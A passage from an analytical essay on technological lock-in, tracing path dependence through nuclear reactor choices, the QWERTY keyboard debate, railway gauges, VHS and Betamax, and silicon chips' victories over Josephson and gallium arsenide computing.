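x = 0.3 + 0.7x²

The relevant solution is x = 3/7, so the chance of falling two behind is (3/7)², or about 18%. A planner who has made no mistake therefore abandons the better design nearly one time in five. The planner never finds out, because using A gives no information about B.

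A more patient planner is less likely to abandon a good B. If next year's success counts for 99% as much as this year's, the planner lets B fall four failures behind and abandons a good B only about 3% of the time. *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* (Francetich and Kreps, 2023) discusses the same tension in choosing a method. A goal that counts every period equally favours methods sure to reveal enough of the truth. Economists more often discount future rewards, as the planner here does, and stopping early can then be the right choice.

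*Tortoises and Hares* (Cowan, 1991) uses a formal model to show that central control, such as a government's, can raise the expected value of the whole process of choosing a technology. Even then, one technology comes to dominate, and it is not necessarily the best.

Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors resemble a slot machine abandoned after early losses. They performed badly at first, and the government turned towards light-water reactors. From the mid-1980s the gas-cooled reactors ran more reliably than other types. Britain reconsidered its decision in that decade but did not change it.

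American officials made a different mistake. Milton Shaw, a protégé of Rickover who had led the Shippingport team, became head of the AEC's reactor development division in 1964. From about 1968 he put its resources into a single project, a fast breeder reactor cooled by liquid metal, which would make more fuel than it used. The national laboratories' research on other designs ended, and in time so did much of their safety research. Shaw hardly consulted the laboratories' senior staff, according to Rofer, a chemist whose division at Los Alamos closed in the reorganisation.

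Shaw chose the breeder because forecasters expected uranium to run short, and he persisted even though two sodium-cooled breeders had already partially melted down, in 1955 and 1966. Prospectors then found more uranium, costs rose, and the prototype at Clinch River in Tennessee was never finished. Rofer believes that the cancelled safety research could have prevented the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Nobody can check that, but both accidents involved a loss of cooling water, which the research was meant to study.

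Unlike a slot machine that nobody plays, a neglected reactor design also becomes harder to use over time, because its engineers leave and its test results age. Rofer judges that the experiments of the 1960s barely amount to proof of concept today, since regulations and technology have changed too much for the old data to be reliable. A government that returns to a neglected design may have to start the learning again.

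### Was light water the worse design?

Cowan wrote that experts considered light water inferior, but conceded that nobody can prove it. By a superior technology he meant the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the survivor. To find out which one that was, we would need to know how well heavy water or gas graphite would have worked after decades of the attention that light water received. The evidence available at different times pointed in different directions:

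| Evidence | Light water | Alternatives | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry studies, 1951–53 | 6.4 and 6.8 mills per kilowatt-hour | Fast breeder 6.5; sodium-cooled graphite 10.3 | Even the widest gap might lie within the margin of uncertainty |
| J. A. Lane's estimates, published in 1957 | At least 14.7 mills | Gas graphite 4.7 | The water plants were small |
| Average load factors up to 1987 | 63% | Heavy water 73% | No adjustment for regulation |

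The industry studies favoured light water, but put its cost only a tenth of a mill below the breeder's. Lane, using data from the 1955 Geneva conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy and later figures, estimated that light water would cost more than three times as much as gas graphite. His water plants were small, which counted against them because engineers expected large plants to produce much cheaper power. His light water estimate was more than double that of the industry studies, which suggests how little anyone knew about the costs. Advocates of each design also often had a stake in it. In a 1957 debate in the trade magazine *Nucleonics*, a vice president of Canada's atomic energy company defended natural uranium, while a Westinghouse representative defended enriched uranium.

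Load factors are better evidence because they come from working plants. A load factor is the electricity a reactor produces as a share of what it would produce running at full power all the time. Heavy water had the higher load factors, partly because Canadian reactors can change fuel without shutting down and partly because their operator, Ontario Hydro, had a strong record. Light water did much better when Cowan compared averages by country, because of Belgium and Sweden, but it still trailed heavy water.

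Later writers have been surer than he was. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) says light water blocked designs that were "both safer and more economical", a claim that goes beyond his evidence. Lindberg, in Nuclear Engineering International, objects that light water uses its fuel inefficiently and leaves a difficult waste problem. Both objections are reasonable, but a reactor that uses uranium inefficiently can still produce cheap electricity if uranium is cheap.

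Light water reactors also have defenders. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* revisits Bupp and Derian's book and concludes that three more decades of operation justified much of the optimism they criticised, at least on technical grounds. An article in Breakthrough Journal offers a simpler account of the 1960s and 1970s, in which American companies were building proven light water plants at competitive cost, with established suppliers, and had little reason to attempt a first-of-a-kind design. This is compatible with lock-in, since a head start produces proven plants and established suppliers. Defenders and critics disagree about whether a rival design would have done better with the same head start, which building more light water reactors cannot show.

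The load-factor case against light water has weakened since 1987. The world's reactors averaged 83.7% in 2025, according to World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), with the largest gains in the 1980s and 1990s. Most of those reactors use light water, so its load factor has risen by roughly twice the ten points that once separated it from heavy water. The improvement is evidence that light water could become a good design, but we would also expect it if whichever design was ahead improved through use.

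Soviet experience is some evidence for the design's merits. Soviet engineers also developed a pressurised water reactor, without American subsidies or turnkey contracts, and Russia still exports it. But the Soviet navy used pressurised water reactors too, so its submarine programme may have had a similar influence on the civilian design.

### The field in 2025 and 2026

The latest count in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors* gives 417 operating reactors. Of these, 350 are light-water reactors, which make up 84% of the total and 90% of capacity. Another 46 are heavy-water reactors, ten are water-cooled graphite reactors, nine are gas-cooled and two are fast breeders. IAEA's *Under Construction Reactors* (2025) lists 62 reactors under construction in December 2025, of which 57 are light-water reactors, four are fast breeders and one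 is a heavy-water reactor.

Countries that chose designs other than light water have kept their reactors for a long time. Eight of Britain's nine reactors are still advanced gas-cooled, as World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report 2025* (2025) records, because its switch to light water in the late 1970s produced only one completed plant, Sizewell B. Canada runs 17 heavy water reactors, and India connected a new one in 2025. But Canada has now also adopted a light water design, the boiling water reactor, and construction of one began at Darlington in Ontario in June 2026, according to World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database*.

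American-style regulation also makes it harder to move away from light-water reactors. It developed alongside the design and is highly prescriptive, so a company with a different reactor has to fit it into requirements that assume ordinary water. Lindberg's article in Nuclear Engineering International cites a 1996 paper by Robin Cowan and Staffan Hultén for three possible ways out of this lock-in: a crisis in the existing technology, a change in regulation, and a niche market in which a newcomer can improve before it competes directly. Lindberg doubts that a crisis would help, since a loss of confidence in light water would more likely end the construction of nuclear plants altogether.

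Gas-cooled reactors look more promising in a niche. They can run hotter than light water reactors, which makes them useful for industrial heat as well as electricity. China already operates a small high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, and on 6 November 2026 it began building a 600-megawatt one at Xuwei. The new reactor is to supply steam to nearby chemical plants alongside light water reactors.

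## Since 1990: the dispute over whether inferior technologies win

QWERTY became the main test of whether markets settle on inferior technologies partly because researchers can time typists on two keyboards but cannot rerun the history of nuclear power with a different reactor in the lead. In 1985 David had repeated a claim that typists who switched to the Dvorak keyboard recovered the cost of retraining within ten days. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented that layout in 1936. In *The Fable of the Keys*, the American economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) checked the evidence and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative.

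### What the typing trials measured

The ten-day claim came from a 1944 US Navy trial. Liebowitz and Margolis searched several national libraries for the report, found a copy held by a group that promotes the Dvorak keyboard, and summarised its faults in *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996).

The Navy retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak keyboard. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%. But the report used the first and last tests to calculate the Dvorak group's gain, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured gain on QWERTY by almost half. Dvorak also had a stake in the result because he owned the patent. He ran the Navy trial himself, according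 to Earle Strong, a Pennsylvania State University professor who later conducted his own trial.

Strong worked for the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, and published his results in 1956. He retrained ten government typists on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day, and they took well over 25 days to regain their old speeds. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Strong advised the government not to switch. His groups were small, but he treated them alike, which the Navy had not done. His results are useful for deciding whether to retrain experienced typists, but less useful for deciding which layout a beginner should learn.

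Other estimates of Dvorak's advantage are modest. In 1973, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster after 104 hours of retraining on Dvorak. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the advantage at 2% to 6% at most, and the design expert Donald Norman told Puffert that it was about 10%.

Suppose a typist types for 1,000 hours a year and needs 100 hours of retraining to regain the old speed, roughly as in Strong's trial. A layout that is 2.6% faster saves about 25 hours a year, so the typist recovers the retraining time in about four years. At 6% this takes a little under two years, and at 10% a little over one. These periods would be longer if the typist could have spent the 100 hours getting faster on QWERTY. An employer whose typists often leave would have little reason to pay for the retraining.

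The economist Brad DeLong argued in a 2005 comment that the remaining doubt counted against the critics, because if nobody knew after a century which keyboard layout was better, the market had failed to collect information that it should have collected. A reader quotes his comment under *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013), a blog post hostile to David. DeLong's argument is strong only if the information was worth its cost, and an advantage of a few per cent gives nobody much reason to pay for a large trial.

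Liebowitz and Margolis did much less to undermine David's account of how QWERTY spread through typing schools and offices. They showed that QWERTY had serious competition. In 1889, for example, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. They also argued that makers of rival machines could have trained typists themselves but, as Puffert points out, gave no evidence that makers did so while QWERTY was taking over.

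### Why would nobody profit from fixing the mistake?

Liebowitz and Margolis then turned from the keyboard to the theory in their 1995 paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They took up Arthur's example in which everyone picks technology A, although B would eventually pay more. They argued that a firm that owned B could itself cover the 63 units of subsidy needed early on and recover the money from later users.

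Liebowitz and Margolis also found a gap in the example. If each adopter's payoff depends only on how many people adopted earlier, everyone would rather wait, and neither technology would get started. Something has to reward early adopters, and they argued that whatever does so will usually also favour the better technology.

Liebowitz and Margolis illustrated this with two towns, A and B, where firms gain from having other firms nearby. A landowner in either town can offer early arrivals cheap plots and earn the money back in higher rents once the town has grown. If there are 100 firms and the payoffs rise with every tenth arrival, the firms gain 1,450 units in total if they all choose A and 1,750 if they all choose B. (Liebowitz and Margolis print 2,090 for B, which counts one group of ten too many.) The landowner in B can therefore outbid the landowner in A, even though B looks worse to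 the first firm.

The argument works only if someone knows that B will be better and owns enough of it to collect the later gains. Patents, copyright and land titles can provide that ownership. The knowledge is harder to get, and Liebowitz and Margolis conceded that without it the wrong technology could win.

### Three degrees of path dependence

That concession led them to sort path dependence into three degrees. They illustrated the second and third with invented versions of the contest between the home video formats VHS and Betamax.

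| Degree | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts and does no harm | A factory's owners choose a power system, knowing its long-term effects, and keep it for decades |
| Second | An early choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | Buyers settle on VHS before anyone learns that Betamax will become far better |
| Third | People know of a better choice that they could reach at a worthwhile cost, but do not make it | Most buyers prefer Betamax, but each is unaware that the others do, so all of them buy VHS |

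Liebowitz and Margolis argued that only third-degree path dependence conflicts with standard economics, and that nobody had documented a case of it. David's account of the keyboard would qualify if he was right that switching paid for itself in ten days, since he blamed "decentralized decision making" for the failure to switch.

Their standard is demanding because it includes the cost of organising a change. If a million users would each gain from switching together, but coordinating them would cost more than their total gain, then not switching is efficient by this definition. Almost anything that keeps people from switching can count as such a cost. To show avoidable waste, a critic must therefore describe a specific remedy and show that its benefits would have exceeded its full cost.

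They allowed one theoretical exception, Cowan's slot-machine model, which they classed as third-degree path dependence because a planner could do better than private buyers. They were more critical of the claim that electric cars might be superior today if carmakers had developed them from the start, writing that it can be neither proved nor refuted. The case against light water reactors has the same problem.

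### The replies of David and Puffert

Puffert answered that poor foresight is normal when a technology is new. In Arthur's example, A could win because everyone, including B's owner, wrongly expects A to stay ahead. The economist Kenneth Arrow had already made this point in his foreword to Arthur's collected papers, saying that the model applies when people form expectations from limited information. Liebowitz and Margolis would call the result second-degree path dependence and not pursue it further. To Puffert it is the interesting case, because the market has reached an outcome that nobody would have chosen with better knowledge.

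The two sides also mean different things by lock-in. David and Arthur use the term for a stable outcome, which can be inefficient compared with what might have happened but cannot be easy to remedy. This definition rules out the example of remediable lock-in that Liebowitz and Margolis ask for.

David objected in 2000 that economists had developed the idea of market failure for models in which nothing changes over time, whereas path dependence describes a process. A path-dependent process can lead a market to any of many outcomes, all of them efficient. Puffert added that it still matters who wins, because two rival formats may serve customers equally well while one owner makes a fortune and the other loses its investment. The three degrees of path dependence do not account for this difference between owners.

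Puffert conceded that the costs of switching keyboard layouts would outweigh the benefits, but said that modest support remains for David's claim that history left people with a somewhat less efficient layout.

His stronger example of waste was the small coal wagons on British railways. Collieries owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways to carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. The railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The historian Peter Scott estimated that replacing them and the associated equipment would have cut operating costs by about 56% and returned about 24% a year to society. But the wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised the coal and railway industries after the Second World War.

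The obstacle to replacement was the expense of getting so many owners to agree, as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict. But much of that expense came from the ownership rules, and replacement followed soon after the government changed them. Whether this was third-degree path dependence depends on what it would have cost to change the rules earlier, which Scott did not estimate.

### Railway gauge: many regions, many outcomes

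Railway gauge is a better test than the keyboard because builders in different regions chose different widths, and we can see what followed. Stephenson's rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, wanted a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. From the late 1830s some engineers adopted broad gauges to make room for more powerful locomotives. Improvements in locomotive design soon removed most of that advantage. In the 1860s other engineers turned to narrow gauges, which allow sharper curves in hilly country.

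New railway lines copied the gauge of their neighbours, so each early choice spread until it met a different one. By the 1870s, North American railways widely used six gauges. Each region had its own standard, and the changes of gauge between regions slowed traffic and raised costs.

The later history of railway gauges supports both sides. In North America, a common gauge emerged quickly through mergers and cooperation between companies once long-distance traffic grew. This is the purposeful repair that Liebowitz and Margolis expect. Where a region's network had grown large before a common gauge became valuable, the repair came late or never. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own gauge until 1892. Argentina and Australia were still using three regional standards each when Puffert wrote, and an estimated cost of $5 billion had kept Spain from converting. Wherever railways unified, they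 chose one of the earliest gauges.

Adapters are a way to avoid the cost of conversion. Spain runs trains whose wheels adjust to either track width, and it has built most of its high-speed lines to the standard gauge while keeping its older network. By making incompatibility less expensive, adapters also weaken the case for ending it.

Puffert blames the waste on poor foresight, because the builders of short local lines could not know that their tracks would join a continental network. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this is second-degree path dependence, but it is still costly. Nobody owned a gauge, so no owner could have paid early railways to adopt the best one.

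### VHS and Betamax: an early lead that did not last

Home video recorders differed from railways because firms owned the competing formats and promoted them hard. Arthur wrote in 1990 that VHS and Betamax had started at about the same time with similar market shares, and that luck and corporate manoeuvring had then put VHS ahead. Video shops stocked more films in the more popular format, which attracted more buyers to it. If Betamax was technically better, as many people believed, the inferior technology had won.

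Liebowitz and Margolis give a different history. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975, with cassettes that recorded for one hour, and had the American market almost to itself for two years. JVC, a subsidiary of the electronics firm Matsushita, used similar technology in a larger cassette that recorded for two hours. When Sony matched that recording time, the American company RCA asked Matsushita for a machine that could record a whole football game. Six weeks later, Matsushita had a working four-hour machine.

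RCA started selling VHS recorders in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was ahead of Betamax in the United States. By the middle of 1979 it was outselling Betamax there by more than two to one, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Betamax's picture was no better. In four reviews, *Consumer Reports* preferred VHS twice, preferred Betamax once, and once found no difference.

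Betamax lost despite its early lead, and VHS was not inferior. Puffert accepts that Liebowitz and Margolis succeeded on this point, but he argues that the process was still path-dependent, citing research that Michael Cusumano and two colleagues published in 1992. They found that the feedback from film rentals that Arthur described was real but began too late to explain VHS's lead. Before then, manufacturers and distributors had joined VHS because they saw others joining it and expected a single format to win. JVC had shared its format with several large competitors, while Sony went ahead without major partners.

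Whether the advantage of VHS was temporary remains in dispute. Betamax at first could not record a whole football game, but by the early 1980s it could record for five hours, so Puffert suggests that a passing weakness may have had lasting effects. Liebowitz replied in 2002 that a larger cassette, such as that of VHS, always gives a better picture for the same playing time. If he is right, VHS had a permanent advantage and might have won even after a different start. Either way, the contest is poor evidence that inferior technologies win, though it is decent evidence that feedback can turn a lead into a monopoly.

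### Laboratory markets

In 2010 the management scholars Jean-Philippe Vergne and Rodolphe Durand argued that no single history can prove path dependence. Each contest between technologies happens only once, so nobody can observe how it would have ended had it begun differently. They recommended simulations, experiments and the study of alternatives that did not happen.

In a laboratory, researchers know which platform is worse and can control how large a head start it gets. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had people choose repeatedly between two competing platforms that charged for access, and gave the inferior one a monopoly for the first third of each market's life. In all 60 markets, the participants ended up on the better platform. In a later experiment, *Competing Matchmakers* by Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), markets also tipped to the more efficient platform,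 even where theory allowed both to survive.

Bozzo (2009) objected that Hossain and Morgan had left out the parts of Arthur's model that produce lock-in. Their payoffs had a ceiling, so a platform could not keep improving as more people used it, and people with different tastes did not arrive in random order. Participants could also switch freely each round, whereas a typist who changes keyboards loses a skill. The experiment suggests that a head start alone is not enough to trap people who can see a better option and switch to it easily, but it provides little evidence about markets where switching is hard.

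The result is also fragile. Heggedal and Helland (2012), in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, first reproduced it and then raised what participants earned when they failed to settle on the same platform. The better platform was still better and no riskier to choose by the usual measures, yet participants moved to it less reliably. How much people lose by choosing differently from one another may therefore affect whether the best option wins in a market.

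### Was QWERTY an accident?

Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde in Scotland, asked what QWERTY had been good for. The type bars on early Remington typewriters hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars tended to jam. Kay worked out which letters were neighbours, then counted how often each pair appeared together in books of the period.

For Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, found these totals:

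| Layout on the Remington No. 7 | Risky letter pairs | One for every |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

So Sholes had a good reason for his layout. In a 2011 working paper, *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay read the evidence as support for David and Arthur, but a 2013 article by Kay, drawing on much the same evidence, was titled "Rerun the tape of history and QWERTY always wins". Both readings are possible because QWERTY solved a serious problem that later went away. In the early twentieth century, typewriters that printed on the front of the page, where the typist could see it, replaced the old design. It then mattered much less which type bars were next to each other, and computers have no type bars.

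Arthur replied in 2013 that QWERTY had become a rallying point for the larger question of "whether economic markets can lock in to inferior outcomes". A good explanation of the original layout does not settle that question, because a sensible choice can later become inferior.

Kay's work on other languages adds some evidence of path dependence that he did not stress. Italian, French and German typewriters each moved a few letters, and he found that the changes suited each language. For example, "az" and "za" are common in Italian, so the Italian layout separated those letters. They are also common in Spanish. In a Spanish novel, the pairs that distinguish QWERTY from the Italian layout occurred 1,330 times, while the pairs that distinguish the Italian layout occurred once. Spanish speakers still got QWERTY. Kay tentatively suggests that their market was too small to justify a special layout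 and that American exporters dominated it. If so, Spanish speakers got a layout that suited their language badly because it was already established elsewhere.

The latest study, Galbraith and Kay's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), goes further in the other direction. They examined about 600 letters and other documents of Sholes and his partner James Densmore, and argue that the two men kept the rule about neighbouring letters as a trade secret, so rivals could copy the layout without knowing why it worked. However, the letters contain very little about the layout, so Galbraith and Kay are inferring the secrecy from what is missing. They also doubt David's story about the letters of TYPE WRITER in the top row, because Densmore coined the name and wrote it as one word. In 1872 Densmore was already writing of keyboards that "it is better to have them all alike".

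Some critics deny that QWERTY's survival is path-dependent. They point out that computer users can rearrange their keys with free software, but few do. They also note that QWERTY helps people type quickly by letting them alternate hands on four of the five most common three-letter sequences in English. But free software removes only the cost of the equipment. Users must still learn the new layout and remember the old one for other people's keyboards. People may stay with QWERTY because it is good enough, because relearning is too much trouble, or both.

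### A checklist for lock-in

The dispute leaves four things to establish before calling a technology locked in.

1. Several outcomes were possible. The best evidence is separate regions or markets that began alike and ended differently, as with railway gauge.
2. An early event without lasting merit tipped the process. The event may have been sensible at the time, but its advantage must have faded while its effects continued.
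3. A named feedback kept the process going. "History matters" is not enough. Someone has to identify who gained from following earlier users, and how.
4. Switching cost now shuts out a workable alternative. Users would choose the alternative if moving were free, and the cost of moving is what stops them.

| | Railway gauge | VHS | QWERTY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several possible outcomes | Yes, regions settled on different widths | Probably, since Betamax led at first | Disputed |
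| Early event without lasting merit | Yes, Stephenson's experience at the mines | Disputed, depending on the value of a larger cassette | Yes, if preventing jams was its main merit |
| Named feedback | New lines copied their neighbours | Makers, and later video shops, followed the leader | Typists and offices followed each other |
| Alternative shut out by switching cost | Yes, as with Spain's $5 billion conversion | No, Betamax was no better | Weak, since the gain is probably small |

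A market can lock in to a good technology, so waste is not on the list. Showing waste also requires a comparison with an option that people could have reached.

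## Silicon chips and the rivals that fell behind

The silicon chip is the closest precedent for quantum computing because it is the established technology in computers and several other kinds of hardware have failed to replace it. But engineers have changed the basic switch inside computers before. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, in which a heated wire gives off electrons that a circuit can turn on and off. IBM announced one such machine, the 650, in 1953 and built more than 2,000 of them.

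Transistors do the same job as tubes without a hot wire, so they are smaller, last longer and use less power. But tubes had been in use for decades, and in the mid-1950s transistors were still too unreliable for IBM to consider making computer memory from them (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, *Superconductivity at IBM*, 2012). IBM nevertheless began moving to transistors that decade. According to the US National Academies' 2019 report *Quantum Computing*, computer makers were too small a market to drive the development of new parts, so they used those that the radio, television and telephone industries had developed. Each maker could also put transistors in its next model without waiting for the others, unlike a railway changing its gauge.

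The first transistors were made of germanium. Silicon has an advantage over germanium because an excellent insulator, silicon dioxide, grows readily on its surface. Around 1960, engineers at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian start-up, learned to make many transistors at once on a flat piece of silicon and join them with a layer of metal to form an integrated circuit, or chip. The factory prints all of a chip's transistors together, layer by layer, so a chip's cost depends on its area and hardly at all on the number of transistors. Making transistors smaller therefore makes each one cheaper.

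### Sales that pay for better factories

The National Academies describe what followed as a "virtuous cycle". Better manufacturing lowers the price of a chip, so designers put chips into products that previously had none, such as door locks. The extra sales pay for the next improvement in manufacturing, which is harder than the last because engineers have already made the easy changes. Growth also draws in investors, suppliers and skilled people.

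Over 50 years the computer hardware industry's revenue grew more than a thousandfold, to just under half a trillion dollars a year, while the share it spent on research and development stayed roughly constant. Research spending therefore also grew about a thousandfold, doubling every five years. The cost of a transistor halved about every two years and fell by a factor of more than 30 million. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held because the industry kept paying for the research, not because it is a law of physics.

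This is a form of increasing returns to adoption, and it means that any rival has to compete with silicon chips that keep improving. Suppose silicon doubles in speed every two years. A rival three times as fast as today's silicon would lose its advantage in a little over three years if it did not improve, and one six times as fast would lose it in a little over five. Developing a new kind of chip usually takes longer than that.

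### Roadmaps for suppliers

A chipmaker can print smaller transistors only if other firms have the right lenses, chemicals and measuring tools ready at the same time. In 1987 the US government agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers with a budget of $200 million a year. It helped organise industry roadmaps that showed suppliers what chipmakers would need and when.

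*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes how the chip industry planned ahead. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas and listed what each of the next five generations of chips, up to 2007, would require. They also divided up the cost of processing a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory prints its chips, allowing 35% for the printing step. In 1994 the planners assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Many experts doubted it, but nobody could agree on a slower forecast.

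Arthur argued that expectations about a technology can come true because people act on them, and the roadmaps gave a whole industry the same expectations. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, reports that the interval between chip generations fell from three years to two in the late 1990s. Some people in the industry wanted to slow down and earn more from each generation, but no firm could safely do so while its competitors might not. Flamm, who helped make the policy as a government official, credits competition as well as coordination. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) adds that the roadmaps suited Intel, whose co-founder Gordon Moore helped set them up, because Intel depended on its suppliers keeping pace.

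The 1992 roadmap covered only mainstream silicon chips, so suppliers' schedules left out anyone working on another material. The US government also used the roadmaps to help set its research priorities. Planners were far more open to change within silicon. In the first international roadmap, begun in 1998, they expected to replace every part of the original transistor except the silicon wafer, according to AAAS's *Lessons from Building a Global Technological Roadmap at the Innovation Frontier*. But the roadmaps cannot explain why silicon's two best-known challengers failed, because both had fallen behind by the time the first roadmap appeared.

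### IBM's Josephson computer

One challenger used superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when they are cold enough. IBM's first attempt relied on the cryotron, a switch in which the magnetic field of one superconducting wire makes another lose its superconductivity. About 100 people were working on it by the end of 1956. The contest still looked open in 1961. *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016) reports that General Electric then had a cryotron memory circuit at least as sophisticated as some silicon circuits of the time. General Electric gave up about a year later because silicon chips worked at room temperature and looked easy to mass-produce, and IBM stopped in 1965.

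By then a better superconducting switch was available. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a student at Cambridge, had predicted how current would flow between two superconductors separated by a very thin insulating layer. A small current crosses such a junction without any voltage, but a voltage appears if the current rises past a critical value or a magnetic field is applied. The two states can stand for 0 and 1. (Today's superconducting qubits also use Josephson junctions, but in a different way.) In 1966 Juri Matisoo of IBM, using equipment left over from the cryotron project, showed that a junction could switch in less than a billionth of a second. IBM later made chains of junction circuits with delays as short as 13 trillionths of a second per step, which silicon did not match until the early 2000s.

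The US National Security Agency, which wanted faster computers to break Soviet codes, agreed in 1972 to pay about a quarter of the project's cost. In the early 1980s the project had about 125 people and cost about $20 million a year. Mody puts the total at roughly $250 million in 2016 dollars.

In 1980 IBM asked the physicist Emerson Pugh to compare Josephson chips with the silicon chips that IBM could expect over the next 15 years. His team estimated that a Josephson chip might one day be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip using the same power. At the end of that year, 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the Josephson project. The engineer Joseph Logue, one of the other three, thought that bad management had made it impossible to tell whether the technology itself was at fault. He took over the project for a two-year trial.

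In the trial, a new production line met most of its targets, and a test system of several chips ran with a cycle of 3.7 nanoseconds, close to what IBM had wanted. But the test system used a delay line in place of fast memory, and IBM failed to design a reliable memory chip. The logic circuits stayed switched until the power supply reversed direction, and if it reversed too quickly, a few of them failed to reset. This made a cycle much shorter than one nanosecond look hard to achieve. By 1983 IBM expected a threefold advantage over silicon at best, and expected it to shrink. It cancelled the project on 23 September.

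Silicon won partly on merit. A Josephson memory cell is hard to shrink because it stores a bit as a fixed unit of magnetic flux whose size is a constant of nature, and memory was still a problem when Gallagher and colleagues wrote in 2012. But they put silicon's self-financing progress first among the reasons for the decision to abandon Josephson computers, and later researchers solved the reset problem by building Josephson logic that avoids it.

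Japan offers some evidence of what would have happened if IBM had carried on. Its government funded a Josephson programme from 1981 to 1989, and in 1988 Fujitsu demonstrated a memory chip of the size IBM had needed. By then IBM had a slightly larger silicon memory chip that was about as fast and worked at room temperature. The Japanese programme reached the same conclusion as IBM. A longer trial would therefore probably not have saved the project, although the Japanese engineers were also competing with a much richer industry.

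The silicon design that beat the Josephson computer did not last either. IBM's large computers used bipolar transistors, which reached their own power limit about a decade later. IBM then switched to another kind of silicon transistor, and Carl Anderson, a veteran of the Josephson project, helped lead the change. Replacing the transistor but keeping silicon was much cheaper than starting again with superconductors.

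### Gallium arsenide

Gallium arsenide is a semiconductor, like silicon, and electrons move through it six times faster, according to Smith (1984) in *New Super‐fast Semi‐conductor Material for Future Electronic Systems*. By the mid-1970s many research groups were trying to make computer chips from it. But Smith reported that gallium arsenide chips held several hundred components when silicon chips held nearly 500,000, and attributed the gap mainly to silicon's extra years of development.

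According to the National Academies, much of silicon's manufacturing process did not work for gallium arsenide, so gallium arsenide chipmakers had to develop their own. They needed sales to pay for that, but they could not get the sales until their factories were as good as silicon's, which kept improving.

Gallium arsenide also had faults that higher sales would not have fixed. It has no natural insulator as good as silicon dioxide, which made it hard to build the low-power circuits that now dominate computing. Its wafers were smaller, more brittle and more expensive. Its speed advantage over silicon shrinks in very small transistors, because electrons reach about the same top speed in both materials under strong electric fields.

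The American computer designer Seymour Cray made the boldest attempt to use gallium arsenide. When he lent a Cray-3 to the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in 1993, it had the fastest clock of any supercomputer available, according to NCAR's *Cray Computer Corporation*. The journalist Norris Parker Smith (1995), in *Cash-Starved Cray Computer Closes, Seeks Chapter 11*, explains why the Cray-3 failed. Cray had to buy his own gallium arsenide factory and spend time learning to use it. Meanwhile, his former company, Cray Research, released a silicon machine with similar performance. The Cray-3's only order, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, fell through in 1991 because the machine was late. The intelligence agencies that Cray had counted on stayed with Cray Research, partly because it was less likely to go bankrupt. Cray's company filed for bankruptcy protection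 in March 1995.

Silicon's head start raised Cray's costs and then made customers doubt that his company would survive. His failure is weak evidence against gallium arsenide, though, because he was also attempting a very compact design that needed special robots to assemble it, while defence budgets were falling.

Gallium arsenide did better where silicon could not easily compete. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Silicon’s Speedier Cousins* reported in 1989 that DARPA had begun a programme in 1986 to develop chips from it and related compounds for very high radio frequencies. Mobile phones later used gallium arsenide widely to amplify their signals, and this niche market gave its makers the sales they never got from computers.

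### Many entrants, then one design

In 1975, the business scholars James Utterback and William Abernathy began describing a common pattern in new industries. At first nobody knows which product will work best, so firms enter with many different designs. Then most producers and buyers settle on one, called the dominant design. Firms start to compete on price and scale, and many close or merge.

Something similar happened with supercomputers. In the 1980s many firms built massively parallel computers, which split a problem among hundreds or thousands of processors instead of using a few very fast ones. According to MacQuarrie, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *The emerging commercial landscape of quantum computing*, the number of firms fell sharply after a dominant design emerged. The paper they cite for this dates from 1991, before some of the best-known failures, such as that of Thinking Machines,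 which filed for bankruptcy protection in 1994.

By 1995 supercomputer makers were increasingly using processors from ordinary workstations. These sold for tens of thousands of dollars each, compared with about $2 million for a processor in a traditional supercomputer. The silicon cycle therefore helped to decide this contest too, because firms that used mass-market chips benefited from investment that other customers had paid for. The number of firms also fell because defence funding was shrinking, and Thinking Machines had relied on subsidies from DARPA.

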